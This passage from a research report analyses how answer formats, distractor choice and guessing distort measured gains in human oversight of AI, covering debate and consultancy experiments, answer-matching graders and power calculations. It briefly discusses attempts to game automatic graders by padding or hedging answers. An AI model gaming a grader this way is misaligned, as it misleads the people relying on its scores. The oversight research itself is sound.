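In *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004) gave eight diagnostic questions to 20 gastroenterologists and 20 final-year medical students. Half the questions had five options and half had more than ten. Afterwards each person explained how they had reached each answer, and two judges classified the main strategy.

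On the five-option questions, the students weighed the options one by one in 37 of 80 answers, and the specialists did so in 5 of 80. The specialists usually recognized the illness or worked through the possible causes in an organized way, without relying on the list. With the longer lists, the students' count fell to 32 and the specialists' stayed at 5, but the difference between formats was not significant.

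So the people with less expertise relied more on the options, as the weaker models did on QuALITY. But the study measured how often people used a strategy, not how many points it earned them, and people who explain an answer afterwards may make their reasoning sound neater than it was. The students were also close to qualifying as doctors, and a layperson might rely on the options even more, or know too little to rule any out.

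Medical examiners also use extended matching, a format that resembles answer pooling, in which several patient descriptions share one long list of possible diagnoses. According to *Adding to the debate on the numbers of options for MCQs*, examiners developed it out of concern that a short list can cue a candidate to the right answer.

Frey, Leutritz and colleagues (2022), in *Item format statistics and readability of extended matching questions*, added four such items to an exam that 154 medical students took. Each item had five patients and eight diseases, and students could use each disease only once. They averaged 60% on these items and 75% on ordinary questions with one best answer.

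The 15-point difference looks like an elimination credit, but it wasn't statistically significant, the questions were different, and the scoring was harsher. Students earned a full point only for matching all five patients and half a point for matching three. Someone who matched each patient correctly three times in four would average about 57% under those rules, even if the long list made nothing harder. (This is own arithmetic, and assumes that the matches are independent and that four right also earned half a point.)

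Frey and colleagues found that matching questions separated strong students from weak ones better than ordinary questions did, much as pooling widened the gap between models. *Multiple choice questions are superior to extended matching questions* concludes that ordinary questions are better at identifying students who perform poorly. Frey and colleagues suggest that this earlier paper's result may have differed because it corrected for guessing only on the ordinary questions.

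Another approach is to remove options and see whether scores rise. If students already discard the weakest distractors, deleting them should not change scores. In *Decreasing the options’ number in multiple choice questions*, senior medical students averaged 70% correct with five options and 75% with three, a difference that was not significant. But the knows-or-guesses model also predicts exactly 75% from the five-option score, so the result is consistent with both discarding distractors and guessing blindly.

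None of these studies gives a number that a sandwiching researcher could subtract from an oversight gain. The researcher could measure one by giving both the unassisted and assisted groups some questions in the usual format and some with pooled options. Suppose the unassisted participants score 50% in the usual format and 40% with pooled options, and the assisted participants score 75% and 55%. The oversight gain is then 25 points in the usual format and 15 with pooled options. The ten-point difference is the part of the gain that depended on each question having its own short list of options.

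Some of the ten could still be due to fatigue, since 20 options and five questions are a lot to hold in mind. Participants would also need the unrelated-options control, which may be less clean for them than for the models.

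## Cutting questions to two options: what is gained, lost and changed

Answer pooling lengthens the list of options, whereas researchers who study debate usually shorten it by dropping two of a question's three distractors before the judge sees it. This binary reduction suits debate well, but it raises the chance floor to 50%, and people's scores depend heavily on which distractor the researchers keep.

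### Why debates use two answers

Two debaters can defend only two answers. If the judge also saw two answers that nobody was defending, the judge could safely ignore them, and the question would still have only two real options.

Two options also give the judge an even starting point. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% before any argument began. Consultancy starts from the same even split, which makes the two protocols comparable. A consultant who was right 80% of the time would give judges an advantage unrelated to how well they questioned it.

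Recchia and colleagues point out that with this even split, a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%, so blind trust can't be mistaken for successful oversight. Researchers also get equal numbers of cases with a right and a wrong consultant, so they can measure both equally well. But judges outside an experiment often know which answer the model really favors, and expect it to be right. An experiment that assigns the answers at random can't show whether a method still works when judges have that expectation.

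Cutting four options to two makes a test less precise, because guessing halves the measured differences in knowledge when there are two options and shrinks them by only a quarter when there are four. *Two choices good, four choices better* (Vancleef, Read and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss of precision in a test of children's depth vision. The children had to find the one patch of dots, out of two or four, that contained a square standing out from its background. Sixty trials with two patches were about as precise as 30 with four. Each four-patch trial took slightly longer, but the four-patch test still reached the same precision in less time. Needing twice as many answers is a much bigger burden when a judge has to read a whole debate before giving each one.

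### Which distractor to keep

Michael and colleagues kept the wrong option that QuALITY's untimed readers had most often named as the best distractor. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also kept the best distractor in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For their human experiments, they checked each shortened question by hand and removed any that no longer worked, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. Kenton and colleagues generally kept a wrong option at random.

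These choices reward different knowledge. The hardest distractor is the one a person would rule out last. If a person can rule out some of the original distractors and guesses evenly among the remaining options, their expected accuracy is as follows (own arithmetic).

| Distractors the person can rule out | Four options | Two options, random distractor | Two options, hardest distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
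| 0 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If someone can rule out one distractor, there is a one-in-three chance that the researchers kept that distractor, and the person will then answer correctly. Otherwise, they have to guess between the two options. Their expected accuracy is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or 67%. Each further distractor they can rule out adds another 17 points.

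Corrected for guessing, the random-distractor scores are 0, 33, 67 and 100%, which equal the share of distractors the person can rule out. The corrected four-option scores are 0, 11, 33 and 100%. Keeping a random distractor therefore gives more credit for partial knowledge than the original question did, while keeping the hardest distractor gives none.

The choice of distractor can reverse the ranking of two oversight methods. In the earlier example, Method A taught non-experts to reject two silly answers, and Method B taught them to reject the single tempting one. With a random distractor, Method A would raise accuracy from 50% to 83%, and Method B only to 67%. If the researchers kept the tempting answer as the distractor, Method A would leave people at 50% and Method B would take them to 100%. People would also score 50% and 100% when accepting or rejecting the answers of a model that sometimes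 gives the tempting wrong answer.

So the hardest distractor is the better choice for studying oversight, as long as it resembles a mistake the model would make. The readers who chose QuALITY's best distractors knew the stories, and what tempted them may not tempt a judge who has never seen the text. Kenton and colleagues used a model's real mistakes for one of their tasks, a set of school math problems. They had the model write 32 short programs for each problem, then paired one that computed the right answer with one that didn't, and the judge had to reject the wrong one.

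Khan and colleagues had a more practical reason to avoid weak distractors. Developers had trained the debating models to be honest, and a model assigned an implausible answer would often concede. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would score 100% without weighing any arguments, but the method would still be useless on questions whose answers the model didn't know. Random distractors are more likely to be implausible, so they can inflate debate scores through concessions as well as elimination.

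A tempting distractor can also push scores below 50%. The earlier group scored 23.5% on four options because most of those who didn't know the answer chose the same tempting wrong option. With two options, the group would score 32% if the researchers kept that option as the distractor. If they picked the distractor at random, the group would score 49%, assuming that people who didn't see the tempting option guessed evenly.

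### Converting a score from four options to two

A researcher who has an unassisted baseline on four options might hope to calculate the two-option baseline without testing anyone again. If people either know the answer or guess, the conversion from a four-option score p₄ to a two-option score p₂ is

p₂ = (1 + 2p₄)/3

The 34% that skilled non-experts scored on GPQA would become 56%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, gives a different figure. It assumes that every option produces some impression of being right, and that these impressions vary randomly. The right answer's impression is stronger on average by an amount called d′, measured in standard deviations. People choose whichever option gives the strongest impression, so nobody simply knows or doesn't know. With impressions that follow a normal distribution, the formulas are

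p₄ = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)³ dx

p₂ = Φ(d′/√2)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. In the first formula, the right answer makes an impression of strength x, and each of the three distractors has a probability Φ(x) of making a weaker impression. A score of 34% with four options requires a d′ of about 0.32, which gives a score of 59% with two options.

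The measure d′ doesn't depend on the number of options. Blind guessing gives a d′ of 0 in every format, which is why *Measuring visual information gathering in individuals with ultra low vision* uses d′ to compare tasks with two, three and four choices.

The two elimination readings of the 34% score from the previous section give different predictions again. The table shows all four (own arithmetic).

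| How people reached about 34% on four options | Two options, random distractor | Two options, hardest distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Knew 12% of answers, guessed the rest | 56% | 56% |
| Followed signal detection theory | 59% | 59% |
| Ruled out one distractor on every question | 67% | 50% |
| Ruled out two distractors on 36% of questions, guessed the rest | 62% | 50% |

The signal detection row is the same in both columns only because the formula treats all distractors as equally tempting. If one distractor were more tempting than the rest, keeping it would lower the score.

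If non-experts using an oversight method score 70% on the two-option version, the gain could be anywhere from 3 to 20 points, depending on which row and column of the table is right. The unassisted baseline therefore has to be measured in a new test with the same two options that the assisted participants see.

People's second choices give some evidence about which row is closest. Suppose everyone who chose a wrong option chooses again from the other three. They would be right 33% of the time if they were guessing blindly, about 40% under signal detection theory, and 50% if they had ruled out one distractor on every question.

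*Contrast discrimination* describes a perception experiment of this kind by Swets and colleagues. Observers named the most likely and second most likely of four moments when a visual target might have appeared. Their second choices were right more often than pure guessing would explain. But the simplest version of signal detection theory, the one behind the 59%, didn't fit the results either. Swets and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that stronger impressions also vary more. Judging a chemistry answer may work differently from detecting a visual target.

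The formulas also assume that people have no preference for an answer's position. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well people recognize simplified sounds, adds a bias term for each of its four response categories because such preferences can distort d′. Khan and colleagues found that their human judges favored one position more when they had no debate or consultancy to read. Randomizing answer order stops this preference from helping the right answer or the wrong one, but a judge who picks the first answer out of habit still doesn't use some of what they know.

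A researcher could also ask people to rank all four options by plausibility. The two-option score with a random distractor should then be one minus the average share of distractors ranked above the right answer. With the hardest distractor, the score should be the share of people who rank the right answer above it. Rankings are a better basis for conversion than accuracy alone, but using them assumes that people would keep the same order if they saw only two of the options. People might think harder about two options than about four, so a small new sample of two-option answers would still be useful.

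### Khan and colleagues' debates

Khan and colleagues gave language models a QuALITY story and had them argue about it to judges who could not read it. Each debate or consultancy had three rounds and at most 900 words. The models could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one most likely to convince a judge.

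After a trial phase, the researchers cut the pool of human judges from 30 to 21. They chose people who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well, without considering how often those people were right. The main test collected 953 judgments on 47 questions. The results on two options are below, with scores corrected for guessing in parentheses (own arithmetic).

| Condition | Human judges | Model judges |
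|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 60% (20%) | 48% (−4%) |
| Consultancy | 78% (56%) | 54% (8%) |
| Debate | 88% (76%) | 76% (52%) |

Debate therefore added 28 points for both people and models. It also beat consultancy, by 10 points for people and 22 for models.

The models scored 48% unassisted, almost exactly chance, so the hard questions and the best distractors seem to have left them few clues without the story. Pang and colleagues' model, which also answered without the passage, scored 43.3% on four options, which the knows-or-guesses conversion would turn into 62% on two. The models and questions were different, so this isn't a clean test of the conversion, but it is another reason not to rely on such conversions.

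People answered correctly 60% of the time without the story, which is better than chance. This is a little surprising, because Michael and colleagues' judges put their starting probabilities close to 50%. But signal detection theory would predict that someone who feels undecided can still lean towards the right answer more often than not. The wording of the options may also have helped.

One weakness of the human baseline is that Khan and colleagues measured it in a separate experiment, on 24 different questions. The experiment collected 480 judgments, 20 per question, but having more people answer the same question only shows more precisely how hard that question is. Human accuracy in debates without questions from the judge ranged from 86% to 92% across their experiments, partly because each experiment used new questions. The gain from debate would be 38 points if the true unassisted score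 on the 47 test questions was 50%, but only 18 points if it was 70%.

The models' baseline and ceiling are better matched, because a model can answer the same question repeatedly without remembering it. Model judges with the full story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 62% of their gap. Khan and colleagues report 60% on a larger set of 400 questions. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, has the same formula as the share of the gap closed.

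### A ceiling from a different format

No human judges in Khan and colleagues' study read the full stories. The study took its human ceiling from Pang and colleagues, whose untimed readers scored 89% on the hard subset. But those readers chose from four options, while the debate judges chose from two.

With a ceiling of 89%, debate closed 28 points of a 29-point gap, or 97%. Under the knows-or-guesses model, a ceiling of 89% on four options becomes 92.7% on two, which widens the gap to 32.7 points and lowers the share closed to 86% (own arithmetic). Raising the ceiling by less than four points makes this much difference because the debate score is so close to the original ceiling.

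The conversion is no more reliable for the ceiling than for the baseline. If the readers who made mistakes had already narrowed each question down to the right answer and the best distractor, removing the other two options wouldn't help them, and the ceiling would stay at 89%. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% for their own two-option questions by asking debaters, who had read the stories, how correct the official answers were. They add that the true figure could be higher, because a debater might guess the intended answer even while disagreeing with it.

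Khan and colleagues call the 89% a lower bound. They used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, which should be clearer than the hard subset as a whole. If the ceiling were 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap. New readers would probably fall short of 100%, since some of the original readers must have been lucky, so the share is most likely between 70% and 86%. That is still a large improvement, but it leaves more room for a better method than a share of 97% would.

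Some of the improvement may also come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations, less accurate when they also saw the arguments, and least accurate when they saw the arguments without quotations. This fits Parrish and colleagues' result with human readers. The debate score therefore includes the benefit of seeing the most relevant parts of a story, checked for accuracy. Many real questions have no such text to quote.

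### Nine tasks with model judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate would also help on other tasks, some of which had no hidden text. They drew 128 questions from each of nine sets of two-option questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, did the arguing, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. Every question had two consultancies, one in which the consultant argued for the right answer and one in which it argued for the wrong one.

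Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy across all nine tasks. The difference was statistically significant for tasks with a hidden text and for text-only tasks without one. For the single task with images, the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference was significant.

Consultancy is easy to beat, though, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than on their own. The table compares debate with unassisted answering on the text-only tasks.

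| Judge | Only the debaters see the text | No hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the image task, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge, there was no clear difference either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges when no text is hidden from the judge, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro has as much knowledge as the debaters. If those two judges are the best guide, debate brings little or no benefit on such questions. On questions with a text, every judge did best when given it directly.

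The two-option format makes a small benefit hard to detect. A score of 75% on 128 questions has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, which becomes 15 points after correction for guessing. Pooling the five text-only tasks without a hidden text narrows the margin to about 3.4 points before correction, or 6.7 after it (this report's calculation, treating the questions as independent). Comparing two protocols on the same questions should be somewhat more precise than these figures suggest.

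The choice of distractor may also explain part of the contrast between the tasks. Kenton and colleagues took their QuALITY questions from Khan and colleagues, so these came with the best distractor. For the other multiple-choice sets, including MMLU and GPQA, they generally picked a wrong option at random. A judge that can already dismiss many random distractors starts with a higher score and has less to gain from a debate. Kenton and colleagues offer another explanation, that developers train and select models to answer questions directly, so the models are less familiar with judging debates. Rerunning the MMLU and GPQA debates with the wrong options that unassisted judges choose most often would show how much the distractors matter, provided the researchers used one set of judges to pick those options and another to measure the baseline.

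## Choosing a format with a lower floor, and how many answers each format needs

On two-option questions, guessing makes any difference in knowledge look half as large as it is. A study that doesn't need two opposing sides can use a format in which a blind guess rarely succeeds, though each such format has its own drawbacks and can go wrong in its own way.

| Format | Chance floor | Main cost | Main way it fails |
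|---|---|---|---|
| Ten options | 10% | Writing nine plausible distractors | Weak distractors push the floor back up |
| Select all that apply | 1 in 2^m for m statements (3% for five) | Several judgments per question | Partial knowledge earns almost nothing |
| "None of these" as one of four options | 25% | Rewriting some questions | People can be right for the wrong reason |
| Same four-option question twice, reordered | 6%, if the two answers are independent | Twice as many answers | People remember their first answer |
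| Free response | Close to 0% | Grading | The grader or the reference answer is wrong |

### Changing the list of options

A ten-option question has a floor of 10% only if people take all ten options seriously. Options that a language model writes to fill out the list are a particular risk, as shown by the high scores on MMLU-Pro when the questions were hidden. Mistakes that people and models really make are better distractors. Researchers can collect them by asking pilot participants and the model each question without any options, then using the most common wrong answers. Answer pooling also gives a long list without anyone writing new options.

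A "none of these" option makes elimination less reliable, because ruling out three answers no longer proves that the fourth is right. It doesn't lower the floor, but it makes the test more like real oversight, where every answer a model offers may be wrong.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on MMLU questions with "none of the above" as an option. Accuracy fell by roughly 30 to 50% when this option replaced the right answer, but barely changed when it replaced a distractor. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, fell from 90% to 60% when the right answer was replaced. Students also find such questions harder, and Tam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which average exam scores fell from 61% to 42%.

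Some of the models' drop may come from questions that don't suit the change. If the right answer is missing and a distractor is nearly right, choosing the distractor is reasonable. Tam and colleagues used a model to screen out such questions, but it agreed with human reviewers on only 72% of a sample.

The bigger problem for a sandwiching study is that people can earn credit for a wrong calculation when "none of these" is an option. Suppose the answer to a sum is 15, and the options are 3, 7, 9 and "none of these". Someone who calculates 12 will choose "none of these" and get the point. The option also has to be right about as often as any other. If it were right on half the questions, a person who always chose it would score 50%.

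A test can also ask each question several times with the options changed, and give credit only to people who are right every time. Someone guessing blindly would get a four-option question right twice with probability 1/16, and three times with probability 1/64. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues did this with language models in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025). They made 26 variants of each five-option medical exam question by shuffling the options, replacing wrong options with "none of the above", and pairing the right answer with one wrong option at a time. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, fell by at least ten points when it had to answer every variant correctly.

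This works for models because researchers can ask each variant in a fresh conversation, but people remember what they chose. Someone who guessed "Vienna" the first time will probably choose it again, so the floor stays near 25%. The paired variants would work even less well for people, who could notice that only the right answer appears in every pair.

### Select all that apply

In a select-all question, any number of statements can be true, and the person has to tick every true one and no others. With m statements there are 2^m possible answers, so the floor is 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. Hints raise the floor. If people know that exactly two of five statements are true, only ten answers are possible, and the floor rises from 3% to 10%.

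The drawback of the low floor is that people who judge most statements correctly can still often get the whole question wrong. Suppose a person judges each of five statements correctly with the same probability, and the judgments are independent. The table shows how often they get the whole question right and how many statements they get wrong on average (own arithmetic).

| Chance of judging a statement correctly | Whole question right | Statements wrong |
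|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Raising accuracy on single statements from 50% to 60% adds five points to the whole-question score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 26. An oversight method that helps beginners a little will therefore look much weaker than one that helps nearly competent people by the same amount.

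The last column is the edit distance, the number of ticks a person would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. It falls in equal steps as people improve, so it is useful to report alongside the whole-question score. But it needs its own baseline, because a person can score well by leaving everything blank. If only one of five statements is true, ticking nothing gives an edit distance of 1, the same as judging 80% of the statements correctly.

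People tend to tick too few options on select-all questions. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, collected 1,604 such questions on subjects such as law, news and biomedicine. Non-experts got 17.9% of them entirely right, and the best model tested got 41.8%. About 61% of the options that non-experts ticked were correct, but they ticked only 54% of the options they should have. On average, they chose 0.6 too few options per question.

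Scores depend heavily on knowing how many options to tick. When Xu and colleagues told three models how many options were correct on each question, the models' average score rose from 33% to 54%. A method that only encouraged people to tick more boxes could also raise scores without improving their judgment of any statement. Reporting the average number of ticks in each condition would help to detect this.

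### Free response and answer matching

Using free-response questions is the most direct way to remove the effect of answer options. A blind guess at such a question is almost never right, unless the question itself narrows the possibilities, as "Which planet...?" does.

Scores usually fall when the answer options are removed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares accuracy on news questions with and without options. Accuracy was about 11 points higher with options for the strongest model and 21 points higher for the weakest. We would expect this pattern if options help the least knowledgeable test-takers most.

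Free-form answers are hard to grade because a person can express a right answer in many ways, and paying experts to read thousands of responses is too expensive. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a language model checks whether each response means the same as a reference answer. The model doesn't need to determine whether the response is true. Under their rules, a response may add detail but has to cover everything in the reference, and a number has to be within 1% of the reference value.

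To check the method, two of the researchers graded about 800 free responses from four models on each of two question sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They compared automatic graders with these human grades using Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance much as the corrected score does for accuracy:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On both sets, recent models given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Models that judged correctness without a reference did worse. More than 80% of the errors made by the strongest of these models came from accepting wrong answers.

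The clearest figures come from a set of math problems, where software could establish which free responses were right.

| How the answers were scored | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Large model (DeepSeek-V3) with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Small model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
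| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Two formats can give nearly the same average without measuring the same thing. In the row for options judged separately, the model had to accept the right option and reject all the others. It scored about 50%, very close to the 52% it scored on free response, but the low π means that it often succeeded on different questions.

The change of format also changed the models' ranking. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro, while several of OpenAI's GPT models rose. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models. The models wrote shorter answers when they had no options to discuss, which saved roughly as much money as the grader cost.

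The main drawback was losing questions, because many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options and others have several good answers. A first screen cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to 5,500. Human graders then kept 493 of the 800 they sampled from those, and 126 of GPQA Diamond's 198. Law, psychology and history lost the most. A sandwiching researcher who converts a question set this way should expect a different mix of subjects and should measure the unassisted baseline again on the remaining questions.

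High agreement also shows only that the grader compares answers as a person would, not that the reference answer is right. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a grader that scored a correct answer as 0 because the reference answers were out of date. Deliberate tricks seem less of a worry. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) found that padding or hedging answers generally didn't raise scores, and that right-or-wrong grading was harder to game than partial credit, though one small grading model gave scores that were far too high.

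All of these tests used answers written by models. People write fragments, misspell names and change their minds halfway through a sentence, so a researcher should grade a sample of participants' answers by hand before trusting the automatic grades.

### Novices answering biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied how much language models help people with little biology training. Most of its tests had low floors. The study has the same parts as sandwiching, though the paper doesn't call it that: novices, models that know more than the novices do, and, on four of the eight tests, experts.

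Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, worked on written questions and alternated between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer tasks, usually one each, in a single condition. Everyone could search the web, and people in the assisted condition could also use several 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Time limits ran from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

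Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group.

A higher floor would have made the same gain look much smaller. If these people had known 5% and 17% of the answers to four-option questions and guessed the rest, they would have scored about 29% and 38%. Accuracy would have risen by a factor of only 1.3, and the odds ratio would have been about 1.5 (own arithmetic).

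Three of the tests used select-all questions with four to ten statements. On one, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On another, the novice scores were 10.4% and 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the expert scores are a poor upper bound on performance.

If every question had five statements and errors were independent, the score would rise from 5.1% to 27.7% when the share of statements judged correctly rose from about 55% to 77%. That is a large gain, but not a fivefold increase in knowledge. Edit distance, which Zhang and colleagues also reported, was lower with the models on all three tests and at every half-hour checkpoint, so the gain doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

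A low floor also does not show that people were overseeing the models. On the third select-all test, novices with the models scored 25.3%, while the models alone scored 49.2%. Guessing rarely works on free-response and select-all questions, but participants can copy a model's answer in any format.

One test, a long task in several parts, showed no gain. Novices scored 58.2% without the models and 53.4% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to add because everyone was given the scientific paper that the task was based on. The instructions also left out a part of the task by mistake. With about 15 participants, the test could have detected only a large effect.

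A format can also be too hard. On one of the coding tasks, both groups scored zero, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models helped. Answer options, hints or partial credit would have given people who had learned something a chance to show it.

Zhang and colleagues found that people with access to the models wrote responses that were about 38 words longer on average and had more step-by-step lists. A grader could therefore often guess which condition an answer came from. Asking participants for a short final answer, separate from their working, would keep differences in style from affecting the grades.

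### How many answers each format needs

Suppose a researcher expects non-experts to know 12% of the answers without help, the share that the knows-or-guesses model gives for GPQA, and 22% with an oversight method. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of announcing one when there is none. For two separate groups of independent answers, the number needed in each group is approximately

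n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the scores the researcher expects without and with the method. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The scores for each format come from the knows-or-guesses model, and the results are this report's own calculations.

| Format | Score without the method | Score with the method | Answers per group |
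|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 12% | 22% | 218 |
| Ten options | 20.8% | 29.8% | 363 |
| Four options | 34% | 41.5% | 652 |
| Two options | 56% | 61% | 1,521 |

The two-option study needs seven times as many answers as the free-response study, mostly because the gap is half as wide. The formula squares the gap, so halving it quadruples the number of answers needed. The rest of the increase comes from scores near 50% varying more by chance than scores near 12% or 22%.

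Guessing adds proportionally fewer answers to the number a study needs when people know more. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of answers people know, a study needs 354 free responses per group, 537 answers with four options, or 903 with two. A lower floor therefore helps most on questions that non-experts can seldom answer, which are the kind sandwiching studies favor.

The free-response figure is a little low, because a grader's mistakes raise the floor on expected scores and lower the ceiling. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, the expected scores become 15.8% and 24.8%, and the number needed rises from 218 to 310. People may also recognize answers that they couldn't have produced. If they could produce only half of the answers they know, the expected scores with a perfect grader would be 6% and 11%, and the study would need 485 free responses,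 which is still fewer than 652.

### When answers are not independent

The formula treats every answer as independent, as if each came from a different person answering a different question. Real studies can't recruit a new person and write a new question for every answer. Zhang and colleagues' ten novices gave about 400 answers between them. Two answers from the same person are partly redundant because a capable person tends to get both right, and two answers to the same question are partly redundant because everyone is more likely to get an easy question right.

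Suppose each judge gives m answers, all in one condition, and the correlation between two answers from the same judge is ρ. The number of answers then has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this the design effect. With 20 answers per judge and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1.95, so the four-option study needs 1,272 answers per group instead of 652, which means 64 judges in each group. If each judge gave only five answers, the design effect would be 1.2, and each group would need 783 answers from 157 judges. Using more judges with fewer questions each reduces the number of answers needed, though recruiting and training judges also costs money.

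The same applies to answers that share a question, which researchers forget more easily. Khan and colleagues' human baseline had 480 judgments on 24 questions. If two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.2, the factor would be 4.8, and the 480 judgments would be worth only 100 independent ones. Adding more judges on the same 24 questions could never raise that number above 120.

Using the same questions and the same people in both conditions removes much of this problem. The gain can still vary between questions, because a method may help on some and mislead people on others. If that variation has a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with 47 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, however many judges answer each question.

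A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of clustering at once. Zhang and colleagues used one to compare measures such as the length of responses. Leaving out their separate averages for each test, its structure is

result = average for the condition + person + person's response to the models + question + noise

The "person" term is how far someone tends to be above or below average. The next term is how much more or less than average that person gains from having the models. The "question" term is how far results on a question differ from the average. The analysis estimates how widely people and questions vary, rather than trying to establish these values for each one, and uses that spread to work out how uncertain the average gain is for new people and new questions.

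For right-or-wrong answers, researchers usually use a logistic version, in which the terms add up to a score that a curve converts into a probability between 0 and 1. On four-option questions, this curve wrongly allows the probability to fall towards zero as ability falls. Under the knows-or-guesses model, a better choice is

probability of a right answer = 1/4 + 3/4 × (logistic curve)

Zhang and colleagues' statistical model has no term for questions on which the AI models help more than usual. A sandwiching study should include one if it is meant to show that a method would work on other questions. Small studies may not have enough data to estimate so many kinds of variation. When their model failed to fit, Zhang and colleagues dropped the term for each person's own gain. This is practical, but it can make the result look more certain than it is if people do differ in how much they gain.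 With ten people, we can't predict much about how an eleventh would do, whatever analysis we use.

Before collecting data, a researcher can simulate the study many times, with plausible variation between people and questions and the right chance floor. The share of simulations that detect the gain estimates the study's power. Simulation is more reliable than multiplying the simple formula's result by a design effect, especially when every judge answers a different selection of questions.

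### When to keep fixed options

Free response needs a third as many answers as a four-option test in the example above, but each answer may take longer to write and grade. If each takes more than three times as long, the four-option test takes less time overall. For a two-option test, the threshold is seven times as long. When people already know 60% of the answers, these thresholds drop to about 1.5 and 2.6 times, so a test with fixed options often takes less time.

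Some oversight tasks also come with options to choose from. A person who picks the better of two model responses, as in much of the feedback used to train models, is answering a two-option question. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, criticize multiple choice because it tests whether a model can recognize a good answer, when most users want the model to write one. They still consider it suitable for testing reading comprehension, checking objective facts and comparing existing answers. Much of their criticism is a reason to use multiple choice with human overseers, whose job is to recognize good answers.

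That is a good reason to show people two real answers from a model, but a weaker reason to show them one right answer and three distractors from an exam, because overseers never get a guarantee that exactly one of four answers is correct.

Fixed options are also hard to avoid in debate and on questions such as "Which of these is the best summary?". They allow comparison with earlier results on the same test, and they can reveal early progress that free response would miss, when people have learned to reject some wrong answers but can't yet produce the right one.

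Balepur and colleagues also suggest, as a compromise, keeping the options but asking for an explanation of the choice. A lucky guesser would struggle to justify the answer, and someone who chose wrongly for good reasons could earn partial credit. However, participants in an assisted condition could copy the model's explanation, so the researcher would have to ask for the explanation after closing the chat, or ask a follow-up question that the model had not already answered.

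## Correcting scores for guessing, and letting people cross out options

A study that keeps fixed options can still change how it scores the answers. Examiners have deducted points for wrong answers since the early 1900s. Frary, in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a 1988 teaching module, explains the usual method, which is called formula scoring. If a person gets R questions right and W wrong on a test with k options per question, then

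formula score = R − W/(k − 1)

A blank answer scores zero. The deduction for wrong answers comes from the knows-or-guesses model, under which people guessing on a four-option test should get one answer right by luck for every three they get wrong.

On a test of 100 four-option questions, one person gets 50 right and 30 wrong and leaves 20 blank. The 30 wrong answers suggest ten lucky guesses, so the formula score is 40. A second person also knows 40 answers but guesses on the other 60, with average luck.

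| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Plain score | Formula score |
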